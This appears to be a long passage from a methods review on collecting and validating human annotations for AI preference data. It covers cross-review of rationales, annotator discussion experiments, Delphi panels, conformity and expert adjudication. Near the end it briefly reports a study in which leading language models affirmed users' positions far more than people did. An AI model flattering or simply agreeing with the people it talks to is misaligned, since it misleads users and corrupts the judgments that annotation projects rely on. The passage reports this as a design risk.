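Self-validation treats an annotator's change of mind as the discovery of a mistake, but people also change their answers for no good reason, as the retests of preference ratings showed. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of the VariErr judgments, points out that each annotator reviewed their own work only once. The data therefore cannot be used to tell a real correction from an unstable judgment. A third round on a small sample of rationales would help, since an annotator who rejects a rationale in the second round and accepts it in the third has probably not found an error.

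Reviewers also sometimes disagree with each other. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), language models wrote explanations for 50 VariErr items in the style of the four original annotators, and two trained annotators judged whether each explanation was plausible for the annotator it imitated. They agreed on 82.8% of 600 decisions. How far this exceeds chance depends on how often they accepted the explanations. If each had accepted 80%, they would have agreed on 68% by chance, and kappa would be only 0.46.

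Reviewers also miss errors. *WarBias* (2026), a test set for stereotypes about displaced people and veterans, planted errors among the sentences that volunteers were reviewing. The volunteers caught them in 79.8% of 109 reviews. They may also have become less strict over time, since all six of the busiest reviewers rejected fewer items after their twentieth item than before it. Cross-review adds several readings to every item, so projects would do well to keep sessions short.

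### Language models as reviewers

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether a language model could take over the second round. They showed GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, an item with all its rationales and asked how likely each rationale was to make sense for its label. They used its answers to rank the 878 labels from most to least suspicious and checked how many of the 129 self-identified errors were near the top. For comparison, they also ranked the labels by the number of "yes" verdicts from peers, the number of people who had chosen each label, and how readily a small model learned the label during training.

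In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2026) had four open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters write and review reasons for labels on the same 500 items. Each model wrote as many reasons as it could for every label and then scored its own reasons from 0 to 1.

In the table, average precision measures how well a ranking puts the errors first. A perfect ranking would score 100 and a random one 14.7.

| Basis for ranking the labels | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
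|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 15 |
| Small model's training record | 22.8 | 24 |
| Best model in *EVADE*, judging reasons written by models | 26.8 | 31 |
| GPT-4, judging the annotators' reasons | 31.3 | 46 |
| Votes of 100 crowdworkers | 32.5 | 35 |
| Votes of the four annotators | 40.8 | 42 |
| "Yes" verdicts from peers | 46.5 | 47 |
| Votes of the four annotators, ties broken by the training record | 50.4 | not reported |

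The most important comparison for a project on a budget is between the last three rows. Having annotators read each other's reasons was only slightly better for finding errors than counting the four original votes, and a cheap combination of votes and training data was better than either. However, annotators in the second round could see when nobody else had chosen their label, and some may have withdrawn it to conform. Vote counts would then predict the withdrawals well without being good at finding mistakes.

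GPT-4 did almost as well as the peers in the top 100 but worse over the whole list. The models in *EVADE* did worse than GPT-4, but their task was different. People had found reasons for 1.76 labels per item on average, whereas the models produced reasons for nearly all three, so there was much more to reject. Three of the four models gave their own reasons an average score of 0.80 or more when judging them one at a time. They were stricter when judging competing reasons side by side. All four models date from 2024, and much stronger ones now exist, so these scores don't show the limit of what models can do.

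Zuo and colleagues then tested whether removing errors improves training data. They trained BERT, a small language model, on different versions of the labels and measured how well it predicted the votes of 100 crowdworkers on 550 new items. A higher F1 means BERT predicted the right label more often, and a lower divergence means its predicted vote shares were closer to the crowd's.

| Labels used for training | F1 | Divergence |
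|---|---|---|
| All first-round labels | 0.584 | 0.170 |
| Without the errors that annotators identified | 0.550 | 0.251 |
| Without the errors that models identified (12 versions) | 0.586–0.642 | 0.170–0.246 |
| All three labels on every item | 0.450 | 0.118 |

Removing the errors that annotators admitted to made the model worse on both measures. Removing those flagged by language models instead improved F1 in all 12 versions but never improved the divergence. Zuo and colleagues take the F1 result as a sign that models can find errors at scale.

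The last row calls for some caution. A dataset in which every item has all three labels contains no information, yet it produced the lowest divergence in the table, so a model can evidently score better on this measure by hedging. The training targets gave equal weight to each remaining label, so deleting labels made the targets more one-sided and raised the divergence, whether or not the deleted labels were wrong. The crowd's votes also include mistakes. The annotators may therefore have been right to withdraw their labels, but the experiment does show that a project cannot assume removing errors will help a model predict how people vote.

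*EVADE* leaves out the peer half of the procedure. It uses models to score reasons but does not use the annotators' verdicts on each other as a signal.

### A design for preference data

Phan (2026), an independent researcher, proposes a cross-review procedure for preference data in *The Judgment Paradox*, which he published himself. He says the design is untested, but it is useful because it fills in details that a project would have to decide anyway.

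The procedure has four phases. In the first, a pool of experts, preferably five, judge an item independently. In the second, each expert reviews all the others' judgments without seeing names or credentials. The third phase, which is mostly automated, assembles the results and labels the kind of disagreement. The fourth produces a structured record that Phan calls a Rich Annotation Object.

| Part of the record | Contents |
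|---|---|
| Item | Prompt, answers, where they came from, and whether they are synthetic |
| Each expert's judgment | Preferred answer, confidence, main type of reason and optionally a second, written justification, suggested improvements |
| Each review of that judgment | One vote on the reasoning, one vote on the verdict, written explanation, optional confidence |
| Summary of the item | Share of votes for each answer, types of disagreement, difficulty score |
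| Experts | Credentials, experience, affiliation, specialisation |

Phan stores the credentials for later analysis but opposes using them to weight votes. He also wants annotators to explain why they agree with a peer, not only why they disagree.

Having reviewers vote separately on reasoning and verdict is the best idea in the design. VariErr reviewers judged only whether a rationale made sense for its label. A reviewer of preference data may find a peer's reason sound and still prefer the other answer, and a single vote could not record both opinions.

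Reviewers can also answer "cannot evaluate" in both votes. Phan argues that a forced choice would record a reviewer's ignorance as a confident judgment, for instance when a case depends on a specialty the reviewer does not practise. VariErr offered a similar option, and its annotators used it in only 2% of their judgments, but they were judging everyday English. Specialists reviewing each other's technical reasoning might need it more often.

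Phan illustrates the record with an invented case. Five psychiatrists compare two answers to a user who has expressed suicidal thoughts. Three prefer the first answer, which goes straight to safety measures, and give safety as their main reason. One of the three adds that its tone is too clinical for someone in crisis. The other two psychiatrists prefer the second answer, which focuses on building trust. One cites therapeutic engagement first and cultural sensitivity second, and the other cites cultural sensitivity.

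One of the three annotators in the majority then reviews a colleague who chose the other answer. She agrees with his reasoning, which she thinks would be right for a patient at lower risk, but disagrees with his verdict because this patient is in acute danger. A majority vote would record only that the first answer won. The Rich Annotation Object also records the three-to-two split, the reasons on both sides, and the reviewer's agreement with the other side's reasoning. Phan classifies the dispute as a clash of professional frameworks that also involves a conflict between warmth and accuracy, and he would train the model to treat the question as open.

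The example describes only one of the 20 reviews, so it cannot support his conclusion that both positions are coherent. If the other two safety-minded psychiatrists considered the trust-building argument dangerous, or if the two on the other side rejected the safety argument, the same three-to-two vote would mean something else. The reviews are worth collecting only if the project team is prepared for less clear-cut results than these.

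Phan distinguishes seven types of disagreement, and an item can have several:

- noise, meaning inconsistent judgments without a systematic reason
- different professional frameworks
- edge cases, in which the answer itself is on the borderline
- disagreement at the limit of an annotator's competence
- warmth against accuracy
- an ambiguous prompt
- different values or cultures

He suggests telling an edge case from an ambiguous prompt by asking whether annotators would disagree even about a perfectly written answer. If they would, the prompt is ambiguous. The list suits disputes between professionals better than everyday preference data. It has no category for preferring short or long answers, which was the most common cause of disagreement in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It also has no category for misreading an answer.

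The difficulty score combines how evenly the votes are split, how much the experts' confidence varies, how often reviewers reject each other's reasoning, and how many types of disagreement apply. It runs from 0 for full consensus to 1 for the greatest dispute. Phan leaves the weights to a future pilot study.

Whatever the weights are, an item could score highly because the experts split three to two while respecting each other's reasons, which looks like human label variation, or because four of them reject the fifth's reasoning, which may be a sign of an annotation error. A project can use the score to decide which items to look at first, but someone still has to read the reviews to tell these cases apart.

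### When different reasons make agreement stronger

Phan also claims that agreement for different reasons is stronger evidence than agreement for the same reason. He calls agreement robust if one expert prefers an answer because it is accurate and another because it is safe, and fragile if both like it because it sounds polished.

There is a sound argument behind this. Suppose two annotators are each right 70% of the time about a question that has a correct answer. If they err independently and agree, the probability that they are right is

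$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.84$$

If the annotators rely on the same shortcut and always err together, their agreement adds no information, and the probability stays at 0.70. The argument also applies to preferences. An answer that is both more accurate and safer is better regardless of which quality matters more to the user.

Different reasons for the same verdict need not be independent, or even compatible. One annotator may prefer answer A for its accuracy while thinking B is safer, and another may prefer A for its safety while thinking B is more accurate. Two annotators can also choose the Sieve answer for different reasons, one of which is false. Phan's procedure would mark both cases as robust agreement, because it requires only the same verdict and different reasoning. His own record contains a remedy, which is to apply that mark only when the annotators also accept each other's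 reasoning.

A shared reason can also be decisive. If five mathematicians reject the Sieve answer because the Sieve lists primes, a sixth who dislikes the formatting adds little. The weight of a shared reason depends on whether it is sound and whether the annotators could have found it independently.

In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted annotators' explanations in two NLI datasets into categories to study how labels relate to reasons. Some annotators chose different labels but gave similar explanations, so a disagreement on the label can hide a shared interpretation. Individual annotators also favoured particular kinds of explanation. This weakens Phan's claim a little, since two annotators may describe the same thought differently out of habit, but it supports his broader point that labels alone are a poor guide to how people reached them. The researchers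 did not measure whether agreement for different reasons is more often correct, which a real test of the claim would require.

### The cost of cross-review

Each of the four VariErr annotators spent about 26 hours labelling items and explaining their labels in the first round, and about 15 hours reviewing labels and explanations in the second. The totals were 104 and 60 hours, so the second round added 58% to the annotation time. A single judgment took about 28 seconds on average. The 60 hours of reviewing work out to 28 minutes for each of the 129 erroneous labels.

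These judgments were quick because the texts were short and reviewers did not have to explain themselves. Phan's procedure would be slower. Each of n experts reviews the other n − 1, so an item needs n(n − 1) reviews, which is 6 for three experts, 20 for five and 42 for seven. If a written review takes two minutes, five experts need a total of 40 minutes for one item, on top of their original judgments.

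At that rate, reviewing 1,000 items would take about 667 hours. In the earlier example of flagging rules, 171 items still split three to two after five votes, and reviewing only those would take 114 hours. Phan would object, because he wants to know why experts agree as well as why they disagree. Adding a random sample of the unanimous items would be a reasonable compromise.

A project can also ask for fewer reviews of each rationale. With two reviewers per rationale, five experts produce 10 reviews instead of 20, but a single careless reviewer has more influence.

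*ClimateCause* (2026), a dataset of causal claims in climate reports, went further to save time. In the first round, two annotators labelled the same statements. The one who had found more of the causal relations then labelled the remaining statements alone, and the other checked the work. For each relation, the second annotator could confirm it, change it, remove it or add a missing one, and had to give a written reason. This needs one review per label. However, the checker sees the first annotator's answer before forming an opinion, so the project can no longer measure how often the two would have disagreed independently. This is a serious loss for preference data, where disagreement is part of the information.

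### Reading reasons and looking for outliers

A less laborious way to find bad judgments is to have a statistical model flag the unusual ones. *Script concordance test issues, the trail of expert calibration* (Perdrix, Pinsault and Dionne, 2026, *BMC Medical Education*) compared this with reading the experts' justifications. The test it studied scores health students against experts' answers. Sixteen physiotherapists read 21 short cases, each with a proposed diagnosis, investigation or treatment. For each case, they then received a new piece of information, marked on a five-point scale whether it strengthened or weakened the proposal, and briefly justified their answer.

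The experts gave 336 answers in total. The researchers checked these statistically with a Rasch model, which predicts each answer from the expert's ability, the difficulty of the case and similar factors. They flagged answers that were far from the prediction. They also read every justification and looked for any that contradicted the chosen answer.

The model flagged 11 answers and the reading flagged 37, but only three were on both lists. Twenty of the 37 were weak cases in which the justification was merely incomplete, so 17 is a fairer count. The researchers considered the evidence of a contradiction strong in six cases, and the model missed all six. An expert can easily choose an ordinary point on the scale and then write a justification that supports the opposite one.

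Reading the justifications did not reveal one expert's mistakes. Expert 12 had given four of the 11 unusual answers, with justifications that matched them well. Two researchers then independently checked the expert's answers to five cases against physiotherapy theory and clinical practice, and both judged them invalid. The expert had reasoned consistently from mistaken ideas, which a consistency check could not detect. The statistical model could identify the expert but could not explain what was wrong.

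Perdrix and colleagues recommend using both methods. They argue that the eight answers flagged only by the model were valid and that it would have been a mistake to delete them. This is hard to reconcile with the case of Expert 12, at least one of whose four answers must be among the eight. The study is small, its experts were unusually similar to each other, and researchers rather than peers did the reading. None of the combinations made the experts more alike. Still, the small overlap between the lists is a good reason not to rely on outlier detection alone.

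Reviewers of preference data need to be asked both whether an annotator's reason supports the choice and whether the reason is true. The first question would catch an annotator who praises answer A and then selects B by accident, but it would not catch Expert 12 or the annotator who believes in the Sieve. The second question requires reviewers who know enough to answer it.

### Mistakes that every reviewer shares

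Expert 12 was easy to notice because the other 15 experts disagreed. If most of the panel had shared the same mistaken ideas, the statistical model would have flagged the few experts who were right, and peers would have approved the majority's mistakes.

Adding reviewers does not solve this. Suppose each reviewer misses an error 20% of the time, about the rate for the planted errors in *WarBias*. If reviewers miss errors independently, four of them will all miss a given error only 0.16% of the time. But if catching one error in ten requires knowledge that nobody in the pool has, reviewers will miss at least 10% of the errors, however many similar people the project recruits.

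Phan acknowledges that his five psychiatrists might belong to different schools of therapy and still share a gap in their knowledge of a new drug. He suggests asking experts for a second kind of confidence, how sure they are that their expertise applies to the question. This would help with gaps that experts are aware of, but an expert who has never heard of a drug interaction has no reason to feel unsure. Phan also cites research showing that doctors are reluctant to admit uncertainty and that audiences take confidence for competence, so experts may not use the option even when they should.

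Language models used as reviewers have the same weakness. In *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines*, pairs of models on a judging panel agreed on 73% to 85% of their verdicts about chatbots' dietary advice, but the researchers warn that this agreement does not show that the verdicts were correct.

A project can address its reviewers' shared blind spots only by going outside the pool. It could add a reviewer with different training, such as a pharmacologist among psychiatrists, or have someone check the rationales' factual claims against a reference work. It could also send a specialist a random sample of unanimously approved rationales and use the share rejected as a rough estimate of how much the pool misses. Planted errors are cheaper, but they measure only whether reviewers can find mistakes the designer already knew about.

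## Discussion between annotators

In cross-review, an annotator can reject a colleague's rationale but never hears the reply. Discussion lets them answer each other and then change their labels. Someone who chose the Sieve answer can ask what is wrong with it, and a reviewer who misread the question can find that out. But the labels given afterwards are no longer independent, so a project can't treat four matching votes as four separate pieces of evidence.

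The best experiments on discussion are from 2016 to 2018. They used crowdworkers and mostly questions with known answers, so they could measure accuracy, which is rarely possible with preference data.

### One written counterargument

In the simplest form of discussion, annotators never meet. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked crowdworkers whether a sentence shows that a person lived in a place. This is harder than it sounds because a national official counts as living in the country, working somewhere does not count as living there, and annotators may use only what the sentence says. One sentence mentions the United States, Bush and "his secretary of state". An accurate annotator argued that a man with a secretary of state must be a national official. A less accurate one wrote "He was president", which is true but not stated in the sentence.

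The system assigns three tasks, each paying $0.05: answer the question, write a rationale, and reconsider after reading a rationale for the opposite answer. Suppose five annotators arrive one after another and answer yes, yes, no, no and yes.

1. The first answers yes and writes a rationale.
2. The second also answers yes and is finished, because nobody has argued for no yet.
3. The third answers no, writes a rationale, and then reads the first annotator's. If she changes her mind, the system discards her rationale.
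4. The fourth answers no and reads the first annotator's rationale.
5. The fifth answers yes and reads the third annotator's rationale, if she stood by it.

That makes ten tasks, or $0.50 before bonuses, compared with $0.25 for five plain votes. The first two annotators never see the argument for answering "no", so whether annotators get to reconsider depends partly on when they arrive.

In a controlled comparison, 51 annotators only answered the questions and 116 did all three tasks.

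| Stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 59% |
| With a rationale, before reading a counterargument | 66% |
| After reading a counterargument | 71% |

More than half of the gain appeared before annotators read anyone else's argument. A project that collects rationales may therefore already have much of the benefit, although the researchers could not rule out that the longer task retained different annotators. The counterarguments also came from the most accurate annotators, who would be harder to identify in a project without known answers.

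Annotators were not very good at telling sound arguments from bad ones. In an early prototype, almost as many abandoned a correct answer as corrected a wrong one. Counterarguments written by the researchers changed 46% of answers, compared with 20% for those written by other annotators, but the share of changes that were improvements was no higher. Drapeau and colleagues had more success with annotators whose rationales scored as complex on a readability formula. This group's accuracy rose from 63% to 78% after they reconsidered their answers.

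With this filter, the full procedure reached 84% accuracy in simulations that redrew annotators from the collected data. On the same 20 questions, majority voting reached 58%, and a statistical method that estimates each annotator's reliability reached 64%. Extra votes stopped helping after three or four annotators, because the majority was wrong on many of the questions. This is the best argument for discussion, since more votes can cancel out careless mistakes but not a misunderstanding that most annotators share. However, the correct answer to all 20 questions was yes, so anything that made annotators more likely to answer yes would have raised their scores.

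### Live discussion in pairs

A written counterargument can't address the particular mistake its reader has made. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) therefore had annotators talk to each other in a chat window. Annotators first passed a training course on the rules and how to recognise a good rationale, then answered every question alone. The system paired annotators who had answered a question differently and had not yet discussed it with each other.

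Each annotator saw the other's answer and rationale, and the two could exchange any number of messages. The five labelling rules had short names so that people could cite them. Either person could end the chat by indicating that they had agreed or that they never would. Both could change their answers, and the system could then pair them with someone else who disagreed. The system stopped when no such pairs were left.

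The researchers compared this with their own version of the single-counterargument procedure, using 23 difficult questions of the same kind.

| | One counterargument | Live discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 12 | 38 |
| Gain in average accuracy | 6.8 points | 16.7 points |
| Average time for each | 14 seconds | 225 seconds |
| Pay per annotator for each | $0.05 | $0.50 |
| Average number per annotator and question | 0.7 | about 1 |

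By these figures, live discussion cost about fourteen times as much per annotator and question, and produced two and a half times the gain. Annotators spent much of the time waiting for each other to reply. Chen and colleagues suggest that for ordinary training data, collecting more labels and tolerating the noise may be cheaper. They would reserve discussion for test sets and high-stakes decisions. They also tried the readability filter in pilots and found it had little effect.

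Pairing spares annotators from facing a majority in the chat. But if four annotators choose A and one chooses B, the dissenter may have to defend B four times, while each of the others defends A once. Suppose everyone has a 20% chance of giving in during any discussion, whatever the merits. If the others hold firm, the dissenter gives in with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. A project could avoid this by limiting everyone to one discussion per item.

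The second experiment used word puzzles. In a simple example, the answer must relate to "suit" or "tie" but not to "corporation" or "speed", and the candidates are "business", "card" and "knot". The answer is "card", because "business" is too close to "corporation" and a knot is a unit of speed. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8% among 12 annotators. There was no comparison group, and annotators earned a bonus for ending with the right answer. The researchers also designed each puzzle to have exactly one best solution, so an annotator could settle a dispute by pointing out a single fact, such as that a knot is a unit of speed.

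They read the transcripts to find out why people changed their answers. On the sentence questions, they attributed 79% of the changes to a convincing argument, 18% to a better understanding of the rules and 3% to agreement about what a concept meant. On the puzzles, the figures were 55%, 17% and 28%. A transcript is imperfect evidence of motive, because someone who wants to end the chat can also write that the other person has a point. Annotators who had discussed the sentence questions later got 73.9% of new ones right, compared with 66.7% for those who had not seen any arguments, but the difference was not statistically significant.

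### Which disagreements can be resolved

These procedures treat every disagreement as somebody's mistake. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) instead let annotators conclude that a question has no single answer. The study used sentences about where people lived or died, and Amazon reviews that might be sarcastic. Sarcasm has no agreed definition, and earlier annotators had split three to two on every review in the study.

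The study recruited 316 crowdworkers for its main condition. Each labelled ten texts alone, gave a confidence level and highlighted evidence. The system then formed groups of three with one dissenter, under invented names. The groups discussed each case in two rounds, an hour apart. Afterwards, each member privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". A case counted as resolved only if all three chose the same label.

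The researchers looked for factors that predicted whether a group would resolve a case.

| Factor | Effect on resolution |
|---|---|
| Members called the case subjective | Less likely |
| Members blamed a vague definition | Less likely |
| Members saw contradictory evidence in the text | Less likely |
| Members wrote similar amounts | Less likely |
| Two against one, rather than one against one | Less likely |
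| Sarcasm rather than the sentence task | No significant difference |

When all members of a group called a case subjective, the odds of resolving it were about a ninth of the odds when none did. But members made this judgment after the discussion, and people who have just failed to agree may be more inclined to call a question subjective. The label is therefore less useful for deciding in advance which items to discuss. The difference between group sizes is easier to explain, since three people have to agree instead of two. The smaller groups had also each lost a member.

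Groups in which one member wrote much more than another were more likely to resolve a case and, on the sentence task, more likely to resolve it correctly. Perhaps the person who understood the rule explained it and the others had little to add. Groups whose members said the case needed more expertise were more likely to agree on the wrong answer, which is a good reason to send such cases to a specialist.

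On the 25 sentences with known answers, annotators were significantly more accurate after discussing their disagreements. Two small control groups showed no detectable improvement. In one, 24 people simply reconsidered their answers, and in the other, 26 people did so after seeing how their group had voted, but without discussion. This suggests that exchanging arguments caused the improvement. The researchers did not measure accuracy on the sarcasm task, so the results for that more subjective half of the study are only about when people agreed.

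Schaekermann and colleagues also solved a problem that any preference project would face. If only disagreements lead to extra work, annotators can avoid it by guessing the popular answer. The researchers therefore gave annotators with few cases to discuss ordinary labelling tasks to fill the time. Scheduling was harder to solve. About 22% of participants did not complete all four stages, and the researchers had to exclude 26% of the groups.

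### The Delphi method

The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, is a way of consulting experts without requiring them to be online together. Each expert answers a questionnaire privately and gives reasons. A facilitator summarises the answers, leaves out reasons that seem irrelevant, and sends the summary to everyone. The experts then reconsider, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until they all agree. They remain anonymous and never communicate directly.

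Medical researchers often use modified versions of the Delphi method to write guidelines. In *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness* (McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues, 1996), a panel rated whether angioplasty or bypass surgery was appropriate in 1,126 clinical situations, over two rounds. The panel included cardiologists, who perform angioplasty, and heart surgeons, who perform bypass surgery. Repeated rounds are therefore feasible on a fairly large scale, at least with written ratings.

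For preference pairs, a project could collect votes and rationales, send each annotator a summary of the reasons on both sides, and ask for a second vote. This would cost less than live chat but give the facilitator who writes the summary a lot of influence. For example, only one annotator may know that the Sieve of Eratosthenes finds primes, and if the facilitator leaves this out as a technicality, the other annotators never see the only argument that matters. Schaekermann and colleagues chose to forward everything for a similar reason. The facilitator also has to decide whether to report the vote count, since dissenters would learn from it that they are outnumbered, even if they are anonymous.

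### Pressure to agree

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after they had heard several others, who were working for him, give an obviously wrong answer. Many went along with it. Discussion can also cause group polarisation, in which people who lean the same way end up with a more extreme version of their view. Four annotators who each find the short necklace answer slightly better might leave a discussion calling it significantly better. A reward model trained on preference strength would then learn a stronger preference than any of them had before the discussion.

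Grant panels are in one respect a better comparison for preference data than the crowdsourcing experiments, because no answer key shows which applications deserve money. In a 2012 study at the Academy of Finland, Fogelholm and colleagues randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that assessed the same 65 applications. Discussion did not make the ratings more reliable. According to *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, the reliability of a single reviewer in this research was about 0.23, where 0 means reviewers' ratings are unrelated and 1 means they match. Other studies found about 0.2, although one found 0.80.

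Averaging independent ratings is an alternative. If one reviewer has a reliability of r, the standard formula for the average of k reviewers is

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

If the correlation between reviewers' ratings is r = 0.23, the average of five ratings made without discussion has a reliability of 0.60. This assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, which they were not on the hard questions in *MicroTalk*. Adding votes is therefore the better way to reduce noise, while discussion is more useful when several reviewers share a misunderstanding that someone else in the group can correct.

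Grant reviewers tend to like panel discussion. Those surveyed by Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues (2020) in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* thought it clarified differences of opinion, although some complained that colleagues who had not been assigned an application took little part. Their approval does not show that a different panel would have reached the same decision.

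Phan discusses conformity and polarisation as risks of his cross-review procedure, and relies on private first judgments, anonymity and written reasons to limit them. These precautions would help in a discussion too, but none of them prevents conformity in the second label. A private first judgment preserves the original opinion, so the project can always go back to it. Anonymity keeps annotators from deferring to a senior colleague, but they can still notice that they are in the minority. An annotator who wants to give in can meet the requirement for a written reason by repeating one the majority gave.

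Schaekermann and colleagues took all three precautions and claim that their procedure discouraged groupthink. In the groups that began with two against one, the original majority prevailed about as often as it did not (p = 0.44). But a non-significant result is weak evidence of no difference, and the cases in which the majority did not prevail include those that stayed unresolved. For example, if the majority won half of the cases, the dissenter won a sixth and the rest stayed unresolved, the majority would have won three times as often as the dissenter. The study also offered a $0.50 bonus when everyone in a group voted for the correct answer, which gave members a financial reason to agree.

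### Telling persuasion from conformity

A majority usually has more arguments as well as more votes, so counting how often dissenters change their labels can't show whether the votes or the arguments moved them. An experiment could separate these effects by varying which of the two annotators see before they reconsider.

| Information shown | Likely cause of additional changes |
|---|---|
| None | Ordinary inconsistency (the baseline) |
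| Vote count only | The majority |
| A counterargument, without the vote count | The argument |
| Both | Either, or the two together |

Schaekermann and colleagues tested three of these conditions, with live discussion as the combined condition, and *MicroTalk* comes close to the fourth. The studies used different participants and procedures, so their results can't simply be combined. A preference project could run all four conditions on a few hundred contested pairs. The test would be more informative if it sometimes attributed the weaker argument to the majority, for instance by presenting a false claim about the Sieve as the view of four colleagues.

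Phan also proposes testing annotators by having them judge items again later in a different group. If someone switched from A to B because of a good argument, they should still choose B among people who prefer A and have no better argument. If they switch back, either the first group's opinion probably swayed them or they had no stable preference to begin with. To account for the second possibility, the project also needs to retest items that nobody discussed. In the small retest of chatbot preferences, participants repeated their choice only 68% of the time after three days. If 70 of 100 annotators who switched to B still choose it a few weeks later, their new preference is about as stable as an ordinary one. If only 40 do, the effect of the discussion has largely worn off.

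Even a lasting change may be for the worse, because people can remember bad arguments too. Pier et al. (2017) used a design that helps with this problem, giving the same grant applications to several panels and videotaping the meetings. Applied to preference pairs, this design would show whether discussion brings separate groups closer together or only increases agreement within each group. If one group settles on the long necklace answer and another on the short one, a project that had run only one of them would have mistaken that group's preference for a general consensus.

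### Whether the results apply to preferences

The accuracy gains in all three crowdsourcing studies come from questions with a correct answer. Nesta's *To make better decisions find people to argue with* makes a similar claim about reasoning puzzles, which most people fail alone but solve once they can discuss them. In these tasks, a person who has seen the solution can usually demonstrate it. Some preference disputes are like this. For example, an annotator who points out that the Sieve produces a list of primes gives the others something to check. I expect the gains to carry over to such cases.

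Agreement may not be the best outcome when annotators dispute a vague prompt. If two annotators interpret the "postgresql server" request differently, each can learn how the other read it, and the project can then record both interpretations or rewrite its instructions. Written rules that annotators can cite, as in *Cicero*, may help with disputes over refusals, provided the developer has decided what the rules are.

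If annotators disagree about length or style, reaching agreement removes a legitimate difference without correcting a mistake. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that such differences express the plurality of human values and that projects should keep each annotator's label, though it concedes that these differences are hard to distinguish from errors. Discussion may also create preferences. If people often construct an opinion on the spot, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, an annotator with no settled view may accept the first argument they hear. The rise to about 95% agreement among the summarisation researchers could therefore reflect better judgment or only shared conventions.

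Whether annotators should persuade each other depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between annotators who extend the designers' judgment, provide evidence or exercise authority. Annotators who provide evidence about a fact should correct each other's mistakes, but if their authority comes from representing the public, persuading a dissenter removes a view that should be counted. The paper's list of design decisions covers how to select and instruct annotators and how to validate and aggregate their responses, but not discussion between them.

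A language model could also take the other side in a discussion, so annotators would not have to wait for a partner. But in *MicroTalk*, the more persuasive arguments changed more answers without improving the share of changes that were right. Models also tend to agree with whoever they are talking to. Phan cites a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which 11 leading models affirmed users' positions 49% more than people did. A project would therefore have to instruct the model to argue for the answer the annotator rejected. The discussion should also start only after the annotator has answered, because showing arguments for both sides before the first answer did not help in early *MicroTalk* trials. If the same model debates every annotator, it may push them all in the same direction, so that their agreement reflects the model's influence more than their own judgment.

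## Passing contested items to experts

Annotators may still disagree after a discussion, or agree on a wrong answer because nobody in the group knows enough to object. Adjudication brings in someone from outside the group to decide. A mathematician could quickly settle the dispute over the Sieve of Eratosthenes. It is less clear what an expert could add to the dispute over the two necklace answers, or why annotators who like long answers should accept the expert's verdict.

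### Tie-breaks, panels and consensus

In the cheapest design, two people label every item, and a senior annotator labels only those on which they differ. With two possible labels, this gives the same result as a majority vote among all three people, but the project pays for a third label only when it can change the result. The drawback is that one person's taste decides every disputed item. If the senior annotator likes short answers, the reward model will learn to score short answers higher whenever people are divided.

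A panel vote spreads this influence over several experts. Suppose each expert is right on 80% of the contested items that have a correct answer, and they err independently. The majority of three experts is then right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90% of the time, and the majority of five is right 94% of the time. The gain is smaller if the experts trained together and make the same mistakes. A panel can also split two to one, in which case the item is still disputed and the project has paid for more expensive votes.

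Experts can instead discuss an item until they agree, which has the same benefits and risks as any other discussion between annotators. The project then needs a rule for items on which they can't agree, which can be to return to a vote, record the item as open or drop it.

### Adjudication in three benchmarks

Three benchmarks from 2026 use variations on these designs. All three are for testing models rather than training them, so their builders could throw items away.

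In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) sought consensus when annotators disagreed. They collected long research reports written by language models and had other models score them against written criteria. They then grouped reports on the same question into sets of two to four with similar lengths and scores. Three annotators, who held or were pursuing doctorates, ranked each set independently. If their rankings differed, the annotators discussed the set, and if they still could not agree, the researchers discarded it.

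The annotators' agreement rose from 63% before discussion to about 85% after. The paper does not explain the remaining 15%, which may be the sets the researchers discarded. The researchers also removed sets on which human judgment completely contradicted the automatic scores, so the annotators served mainly as a filter. A doctorate also does not make someone an expert on every topic, and these reports ranged from AI research to finance.

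In *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used expertise earlier, by having annotators with legal training write criteria for a good answer to each question. One question concerns a Chinese company that has not paid a fine of 70,000 yuan. A good answer should explain that the authority must send a written demand, that it adds 3% of the fine per day until the surcharge equals the fine, and that it has three months to ask a court for enforcement. A language model, or a simple rule where possible, then scored the candidate answers, and the researchers paired better answers with worse ones. In a pair for this question, both answers mention the demand, the surcharge and the court, but the worse answer omits the surcharge rate. With criteria this specific, checking a pair requires careful reading more than legal judgment.

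One of five master's students in law checked each pair, and the researchers kept it only if the student agreed with the automatic label. The checking took 560 hours and left 1,331 pairs, or 25 minutes for each pair kept. If a student noticed a legal error that the language model had missed, the researchers discarded the pair instead of correcting its label. The filter is also not very strict. When people rechecked 5% of the pairs without seeing the earlier verdicts, they agreed with the automatic label on only 80% of them, counting ties as disagreement.

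*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) used a person to settle disagreements between two language models. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 800 claims from peer reviews of machine-learning papers, such as the claim that a paper lacks a certain experiment. They read the authors' replies and labelled each claim as supported, partially supported, not supported or impossible to determine. The models agreed on 480 claims, and the person decided the other 320. The person sided with GPT-5-mini on 158 of these and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 136, and chose a label that neither model had given on the remaining 26.

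The arbiter had to decide 41% of the objective claims and 38% of the subjective ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had expected subjective claims to need more arbitration, but in this task, knowing whether a claim was factual did not help predict whether the models would agree about it.

### What the adjudicator sees

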